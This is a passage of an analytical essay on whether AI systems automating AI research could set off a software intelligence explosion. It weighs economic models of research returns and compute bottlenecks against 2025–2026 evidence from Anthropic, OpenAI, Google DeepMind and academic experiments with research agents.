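| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

If the number of papers needed to double efficiency triples with each doubling, progress slows down. If it rises by half, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 8 months in total, so efficiency in the model becomes infinite at that point, though real software would reach physical limits first.

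Returns to research effort, or $r$, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the last, and twice as many researchers do that work. The time it takes changes by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

This factor is 1 when $r$ is 1, which is why 1 is the threshold. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last if $r$ is 0.7, and 37% less time if $r$ is 3.

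Progress could be fast even below the threshold. Eth and Davidson think automated researchers would soon far outnumber human ones, because the chips needed to train a frontier model can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. They guess that software efficiency now doubles about every six months and that the doubling time might fall to a month or two. If it starts at one month, an $r$ of 0.7 gives a roughly 30-fold improvement in the first year, before progress slows further.

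Researchers estimate $r$ from history by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson use a median efficiency gain of 28% a year on problems with large datasets. Programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, so $r$ is roughly 4. The other estimates in the table come from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of $r$ |
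|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% interval 0.8–2.4) |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a kind of logic problem) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of Epoch AI's fields, and they cite preliminary work suggesting that $r$ is at least as high for language models. They then adjust $r$ upwards, based on judgement rather than measurement. Better post-training and faster ways of running models multiply the gains from more efficient training, which might double $r$. Measures of efficiency also leave out new capabilities, and accounting for these might double $r$ again. Their best guess is that $r$ is between 1 and 4.

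### Gains that growing compute may have produced

Estimates of this kind treat researchers as the only input. But the compute available for experiments also grew enormously over the same years, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from the added compute.

Suppose research effort doubles and software efficiency doubles twice over the same period, so $r$ appears to be 2. If growing compute produced one and a half of those doublings, researchers alone would have produced only half a doubling. At fixed compute, $r$ would then be 0.5, and progress would slow instead of accelerating.

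Eth and Davidson lower their best guess to between 0.5 and 2 in response to this objection. They stop there because more efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a developer with a fixed number of chips can still run more experiments every year. Researchers can also learn from small runs. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Some kinds of progress, such as better prompts and tools, hardly need large experiments.

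Another obstacle is that a new frontier model can take months to train, however quickly AI systems think of improvements. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, for example, they could cut training time to a third and still have ten times as much effective compute. Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an explosion, not prevent it.

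### How far researchers can replace compute

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines the compute objection using a standard formula from economics, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is the pace of software progress, $K$ is compute, and $L$ is the amount of thinking done by people and AI systems. All three equal 1 today. The weight $\alpha$ measures how much compute matters, and $\rho$ measures how easily thinking and compute can replace each other. The more negative $\rho$ is, the more the scarcer input limits progress.

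Suppose compute stays at 1 while the number of AI researchers grows without limit. If $\rho$ is negative, $L^{\rho}$ shrinks to zero and only the compute term remains. With equal weights and $\rho = -0.2$, the fastest possible pace is

$$Y_{\max} = \alpha^{1/\rho} = 0.5^{-5} = 32$$

Software could improve at most 32 times as fast as it does today, however many researchers worked on it. The table shows the formula's results for other values.

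| $\rho$ | Speed-up with 100 times the research labor | With 100,000 times | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 6 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 10 | 316 | No limit |

Economists' estimates for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15. In an essay, Epoch AI used a figure of −0.4 from American manufacturing to argue that a software intelligence explosion would die out before software became ten times more efficient.

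Progress can be large even if its speed is limited. If software now improves 3x a year, a 100,000-fold gain would take about ten and a half years at today's pace, almost two years at 5.7 times that pace, and four months at 32 times. The two faster scenarios would take longer than this as ideas became harder to find. Davidson defines a software intelligence explosion as a gain of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware. He very tentatively puts the chance of one at 10–40%.

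The maximum speed-up also depends on the assumption of equal weights. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. Raising compute's weight from one-half to two-thirds to match this estimate lowers the maximum speed-up at $\rho = -0.2$ from 32 to 7.6.

The weights matter even if $\rho$ is zero and there is no maximum. With equal weights and fixed compute, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by a factor of only $\sqrt{2}$, which halves the effective $r$. With a weight of two-thirds on compute, $r$ falls to a third of its original value. Eth and Davidson's original range of 1 to 4 would then become 0.33 to 1.33, mostly below the threshold.

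### Estimates that point both ways

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily AI developers can replace compute with research labor. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, which is 1 when $\rho$ is zero. They estimate it from how developers' spending responds to changes in the price of compute relative to labor. If developers spend a larger share of their budgets on compute when it becomes relatively cheaper, the two are good substitutes.

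Whitfill and Wu's baseline model suggests that compute and labor are strong substitutes, so a lack of chips need not stop an explosion. An alternative model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments and puts $\sigma$ at about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra compute. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on research compute and wages, and in a later paper with Cunningham, they call the findings inconclusive.

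The two models differ on how large a useful experiment has to be. If a developer doubles its chips while frontier training runs become four times as large, it can run twice as many experiments of a fixed size but only half as many at frontier scale.

Davidson thinks developers can keep improving software without many frontier-scale experiments. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so developers could run fewer experiments near the frontier. If those experiments had been essential, software progress should have slowed, but it did not. This is one of his better arguments, but it depends on how we measure progress. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, so the measured rate of progress could have stayed steady even if researchers were finding fewer new ideas.

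He also doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research. They typically cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labor to capital, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best at their company. Estimates over longer periods put $\rho$ closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whatever they have most of, and fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise their research within days.

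Davidson concludes that $\rho$ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He relies partly on his own view, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that a maximum speed-up below 10 is implausible. He says the exact value makes little difference early in an intelligence explosion. With 100 times today's research labor, the speed-up is 6 if $\rho$ is −0.2 and 10 if it is 0, but with 100,000 times the labor, the speed-ups are 20 and 316.

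*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a newer model that separates two ways better AI helps research, by getting more research out of each chip and by shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. This is more realistic than the toy model, in which better AI only adds more AI researchers. But the newer model deliberately leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so it can be used to estimate when AI systems could replace human researchers, but not whether they would then run short of compute.

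### Algorithms that need larger training runs

Even with unlimited experiments, AI researchers might find mostly algorithms that pay off only in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that much of past software progress depended on scale in this way. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme model:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Here $C$ is capability, $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. If $A$ and $T$ are both 10, capability is 100. Raising $A$ to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. In the usual model, $C = A \times T$, the same increase in $A$ would raise capability to 10,000.

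If the developer then buys ten times as much compute, capability in the extreme model rises 100-fold, to 10,000. Someone who assumed the usual model would attribute a tenfold gain to compute and the remaining tenfold gain to new algorithms, even though nobody had discovered anything since the last training run. The same mistake about past progress would make estimates of $r$ too high.

But past algorithms may have suited large training runs because researchers were looking for ones that did. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers who expected more compute every year had little reason to search for methods that made the most of a fixed amount. AI systems limited to a fixed supply of chips would have that incentive, as academic researchers with small budgets already do to some extent. The contest to train GPT-2 quickly gives this argument some support, since contestants made large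 gains at a fixed model size. However, much of the improvement came from research others had already published.

Forethought argues that the dependence of efficiency gains on scale could make an explosion either less or more likely. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, it calculates that training efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months at a fixed $10^{18}$ FLOP. Most of that slower progress also came from the Transformer. If progress at fixed compute continues as it has, an explosion is less likely than the usual estimates imply.

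The opposing argument is that larger training runs make new kinds of algorithms useful. If AI systems took over research after training runs had grown from $10^{27}$ to $10^{32}$ FLOP, they might find many good ideas that nobody could have used before. Such ideas might also be easier to spot, because even a badly built Transformer clearly beats an LSTM at a large enough scale. This seems to me a reason to be more uncertain rather than to expect an explosion, because human researchers might find most of these ideas while compute was still growing.

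Forethought's later paper *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that this problem could very plausibly prevent an explosion if software would have improved only half as fast with constant training compute, because $r$ would then be half as large. Eth and Davidson had already halved their range for $r$ to 0.5–2, but they meant that cut to cover all the effects of fixed hardware. If scale dependence alone justifies that cut, and scarce experiments halve $r$ again, the range becomes 0.25–1, and no value in it exceeds the threshold.

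### A rough test of current AI systems

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for $\rho$. They ask how much more research a developer gets done when its AI improves by one point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Their measure of research effort includes compute as well as researchers. They call progress a self-sustaining acceleration if it keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as chips or human staff.

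They multiply three quantities around the feedback loop. The first is the return to research, the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to be about threefold a year, so the return is 1. The second, $x$, is the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point on the index. The third is the effect of better software on capability, where multiplying efficiency by $e$ (about 2.7) adds roughly 6.5 points. Progress accelerates if

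$$1 \times x \times 6.5 > 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x > 0.15$$

Each extra point would therefore have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has recently raised it by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity over that period, which averages 9% a point, but Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

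They also think the effect of each point is increasing, and an average over 16 points can hide that increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, enough to pass the threshold.

The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how quickly software has been improving. The table shows the threshold for three published rates of improvement, with research effort growing threefold a year in each case.

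| Software progress per year | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 0.37 | 42% |
| 3x | 1 | 15% |
| 10x | 2.1 | 7% |

The estimated 9% would already be enough at 10x a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess. At 1.5x, Gundlach and colleagues' rate for small models, AI systems would have to become several times more useful to researchers. The calculation also assumes that better software adds as much capability as the equivalent increase in compute, which is wrong if many algorithms need larger training runs.

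An acceleration could also be brief. If two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI systems are good at improving only one of them, then by Amdahl's law they can at most halve the total cost. Further progress then depends on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect brief accelerations like this because AI systems are likely to help most where they can easily check whether a change worked.

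### Running out of good data

If better data produced much of past software progress, AI systems may struggle to keep up that pace without people to learn from. Forethought's paper on data bottlenecks argues that this would slow a software intelligence explosion but not prevent it. Software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments, so a growing supply of text isn't essential.

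Improving data quality is harder. Developers now filter human writing, pay experts for demonstrations and build training tasks from software that people wrote. If AI systems became better than any human expert, they would have to create better examples themselves. They could do this by thinking for longer about each example, or by setting problems whose answers are easier to check than to find, but both methods would use compute needed for other research.

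Forethought also describes a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the Transformer well partly because people have written a vast number of tutorials, discussions and programs about it. If AI systems invented a replacement, no such material would exist at first, and models that need many examples to learn a new idea might understand their own invention poorly. The AI systems could write new training material, but models often learn less well from AI-written text than from human writing.

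The paper's main reply is that these difficulties would slow every step by about the same proportion. If each step took 50% longer, successive steps of 8, 6 and 4.5 months would become 12, 9 and 6.75 months, so progress would still accelerate. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

This argument fails if the difficulties grow. If the first step takes as long as before, the second 1.5 times as long and the third 2.25 times, the same steps take 8, 9 and about 10 months, so progress slows. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant handicap, such as every new method starting without human writing about it. But nobody has tested this with AI systems that learn mainly from data they made themselves. Forethought also accepts that a lack of data about research work could significantly delay when AI systems first automate AI research.

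### If compute grows more slowly, or faster

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes, contrary to Eth and Davidson's toy model, that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion. The paper then forecasts METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

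Both compute and the time horizon of AI agents (the length of tasks they can complete) grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. In one model, this means that halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, because both training runs and the search for better algorithms slow down. OpenAI's projections, as the press reported them, imply slower growth in compute from about 2028. With that slowdown, agents would complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029, and would reach an 80% success rate seven years later than the trend suggests. The delay is longer for the harder target because more of the remaining progress would happen after the slowdown.

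Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model with two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained at several sizes with roughly the same methods. More training compute lengthened the time horizon at a similar rate in both families. This supports their assumption about how compute affects capability, but doesn't test whether algorithmic progress depends only on compute.

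We can't test that assumption well with historical trends either, because developers hired more researchers as they bought more chips. If staff and compute grew at similar rates, a model driven by either one would fit the past about equally well. The two models' predictions differ only when one input grows without the other, as it would in a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials to separate the effects of the two inputs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labor and compute, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

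If the number of chips also grows, most of these limits loosen. Doubling both compute and research labor in the CES formula doubles the pace of progress, whatever $\rho$ is. In the extreme model of training compute, unused algorithms become valuable as soon as there is enough compute to run them. Progress could then accelerate even if $r$ is below 1 at fixed compute.

The extra chips could come from AI progress. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make the AI better. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of this loop adds to that of the software loop, so the two together can pass the threshold of 1 when neither does alone. At 9% a point, the software loop has a strength of about 0.6, so economic growth or company revenue would have to supply the other 0.4 to reach the threshold.

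We can crudely guess whether it would. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 15 points a year. If better AI caused all of that growth, each point raised revenue by about 7%. If spending on training compute rose in proportion, that route alone would have a strength of nearly 0.5, which puts the total close to 1. This estimate probably overstates the loop's strength, because companies also gain customers as people get used to existing products, and they fund much of their spending with investors' money rather than revenue.

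Cunningham and colleagues expect these economic loops to be slower than the software loop. Developers need power, capital and places to build, and local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

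## What AI systems doing AI research have shown

The history of deep learning can support an optimistic forecast for self-improving AI, though sceptics expect such AI to face the same limits of trial and error. If researchers made most of their advances by trying many changes and keeping the few that worked, AI systems don't need deep insight into intelligence to make more of them. They need to propose changes, run tests and compare the results.

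Marina Favaro and Jack Clark make this argument in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. They accept that ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart. They write that in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and that Anthropic's model Claude is now very good at this kind of work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, made a similar point about the experiment that compared seven years of model recipes and training text. He noted that many past improvements in the text look like ones that automated researchers could find by training models on different data and testing them.

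Cunningham and colleagues suggest a limit to this, because they think better filtering of pretraining text is probably a one-time gain that automated researchers might only use up sooner. They expect post-training data to be easier to keep producing, partly because AI systems could help design the training tasks. Favaro and Clark also say that large-scale progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a developer can run at once. That is close to the sceptics' view, since each trial still needs chips even if automation saves the human labour in trial and error.

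Whether a result counts against the sceptics therefore depends on what the AI system improved. Engineers have always used better tools to speed up code, tune known recipes and clean data. It would be harder to describe an AI system as just a better tool if it found a new method that still helped in much larger models.

### Faster code and tuned recipes

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, resembles the earlier search that found the optimizer Lion, except that a language model, rather than a random process, writes the changes to each program. An automatic test scores every new version, and the search builds on the best ones. According to Google, AlphaEvolve sped up one piece of the arithmetic used to train its Gemini models by 23%, which shortened training by 1%. That piece therefore took only about 5% of the training time, which is the most that any speedup of it could have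 saved.

AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. This is a new algorithm, not just faster code, but it doesn't change how a neural network learns.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several later projects that also improve a fixed score. In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small Transformer and tests each change. The company Prime Intellect ran a large automated search over settings for the GPT-2 speed contest and reported that its agents beat the human baseline. Both projects tune how small models are trained, where a trial takes minutes and the score is unambiguous.

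Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sped the code up by an average of about 3x. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

Anthropic made these measurements itself and warns against reading them as real-world training speed-ups, because the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. A frontier developer's code has much less inefficiency to remove. The rise from 3x to 52x is good evidence that Claude got much better at the task, but little evidence of how much cheaper training has become.

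Cunningham and colleagues find that, in developers' published evaluations, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimization problem but seldom solve complex debugging problems. Anthropic reports one counterexample. After a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the responsible setting in about two hours. The company says this would normally take two to three days.

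In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page system card doesn't mention this. If the claim is accurate, Sol helped researchers apply a training process faster, but there is no sign that it invented a new one.

### A new method that did not transfer cleanly

In April 2026 Anthropic published a result that comes closer to discovery. The company gave a group of Claude-powered agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with one another.

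The score measures how much of the damage from weak supervision a method repairs:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{s - s_{\text{weak}}}{s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak supervisor's own score, $s_{\text{full}}$ is the strong model's score when trained on correct answers, and $s$ is the strong model's score when the weak model supervises it. If the weak model scores 60% and the fully trained strong model 80%, a method that reaches 75% has recovered three-quarters of the gap.

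Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week, or about 80 hours of combined work if they kept ordinary hours. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, around ten times as long, using about $18,000 of compute. The extra time is a fair advantage, since a company can run many agents at once, but the comparison doesn't show that the agents made better use of each hour.

The agents found a new method, which is more than faster code or a tuned recipe, but it did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and that is the test that matters most for the sceptics' claim. Human researchers often have the same difficulty, as Alex Paino said of the changes his team tested for GPT-4.5. The agents also relied on people to choose the problem and write the scoring rules.

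### What share of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, or "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90%, but did not work fully autonomously in any area measured.

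Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the company's index as a way for the public to follow how far AI is building its own next version. Staff built the index from Slack messages and other internal work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports two of the company's caveats, that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

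In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Bloomberg's Shirin Ghaffary called the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, and the speed-up could be large or small. If the shares of work are also shares of time, research would go 1.35 times as fast if the 26% that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before. It would go about 2.4 times as fast if Claude also halved the time needed for the 64% on which it collaborates.

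The actual speed-up also depends on chips. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The smallest data-filtering test that Li and colleagues ran took 26 hours on one H100 chip. If each agent ran one such test, together they would use 780,000 chip-hours, nearly a tenth of what the Allen Institute used to develop Olmo 3. At that scale, choosing which experiments to run matters more than how quickly an agent can write them.

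OpenAI said in September that, by its own assessment, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do, under human direction, well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become far more valuable to research. But the share probably started very low, and they think spending on this use is still small compared with spending on staff and experiments. The share also doesn't measure what OpenAI gets from that compute.

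### Research questions without a score

Much research has no single number to improve. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on such work with the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and can be controlled. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike the kind it was designed for. Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings.

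Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate GPU budget. The original authors then graded the agents' two papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering. They debugged machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers without human help. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' research decisions were much worse than their engineering. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas after quick tests on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data. When one agent tried a few signals and none worked, it concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

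These failures matter for the argument that AI can automate trial and error, because the agents could run a trial but were bad at judging how large it had to be for a failure to be evidence against an idea. An automated researcher with that weakness might have discarded multi-query attention, which seemed to offer little until models grew.

The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. If an AI reviewer could reliably recognise good research, developers could use its scores as rewards for reinforcement learning on open-ended research. The experiment can't show whether these reviewers can recognise good research, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

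Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan had also argued publicly against an imminent intelligence explosion, though the team released the reviews and other records for outsiders to check. To test whether the model or its software caused the failures, the team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software. Nearly all the same failures recurred, though newer models may do better.

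Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on questions like these. If Favaro and Clark are right that most progress consists of fixing and improving things with a clear goal, agents could speed it up considerably even if they still fail to write a publishable paper.

Anthropic has tried to measure models' research judgement using its own staff's work. It picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, showed a model the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better in 51% of cases in November 2025 and Mythos Preview's in 64% in April 2026.

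Cunningham and colleagues include these results in their best evidence for acceleration, but the results come from cases where the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is still informative, because all the models were tested on the same cases.

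### Looking for faster progress overall

If AI systems had already transformed AI research, overall progress should have sped up. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reports no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI, though the company's automation figures might give a different impression.

Even if AI has raised output per person fourfold, as Anthropic's staff estimated, overall progress may not have doubled in speed. In Davidson's formula with equal weights, four times the research labour on the same chips would speed up progress by a factor of 2 if $\rho$ is zero and 1.8 if it is −0.4. Large gains for individual researchers are therefore compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the feedback loop is not yet self-sustaining.

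In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. That would fit with agents succeeding at optimizing code but failing on the NeurIPS questions. However, a test of what models can do only indirectly measures how fast a laboratory is progressing.

Outsiders still can't check most of this. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that might help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain about it.

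No public result described here is an AI-discovered architecture or training method that other developers have confirmed at large scale. But a company that had one would have good reason to keep it secret, so the lack of a public example is only moderate evidence that none exists.
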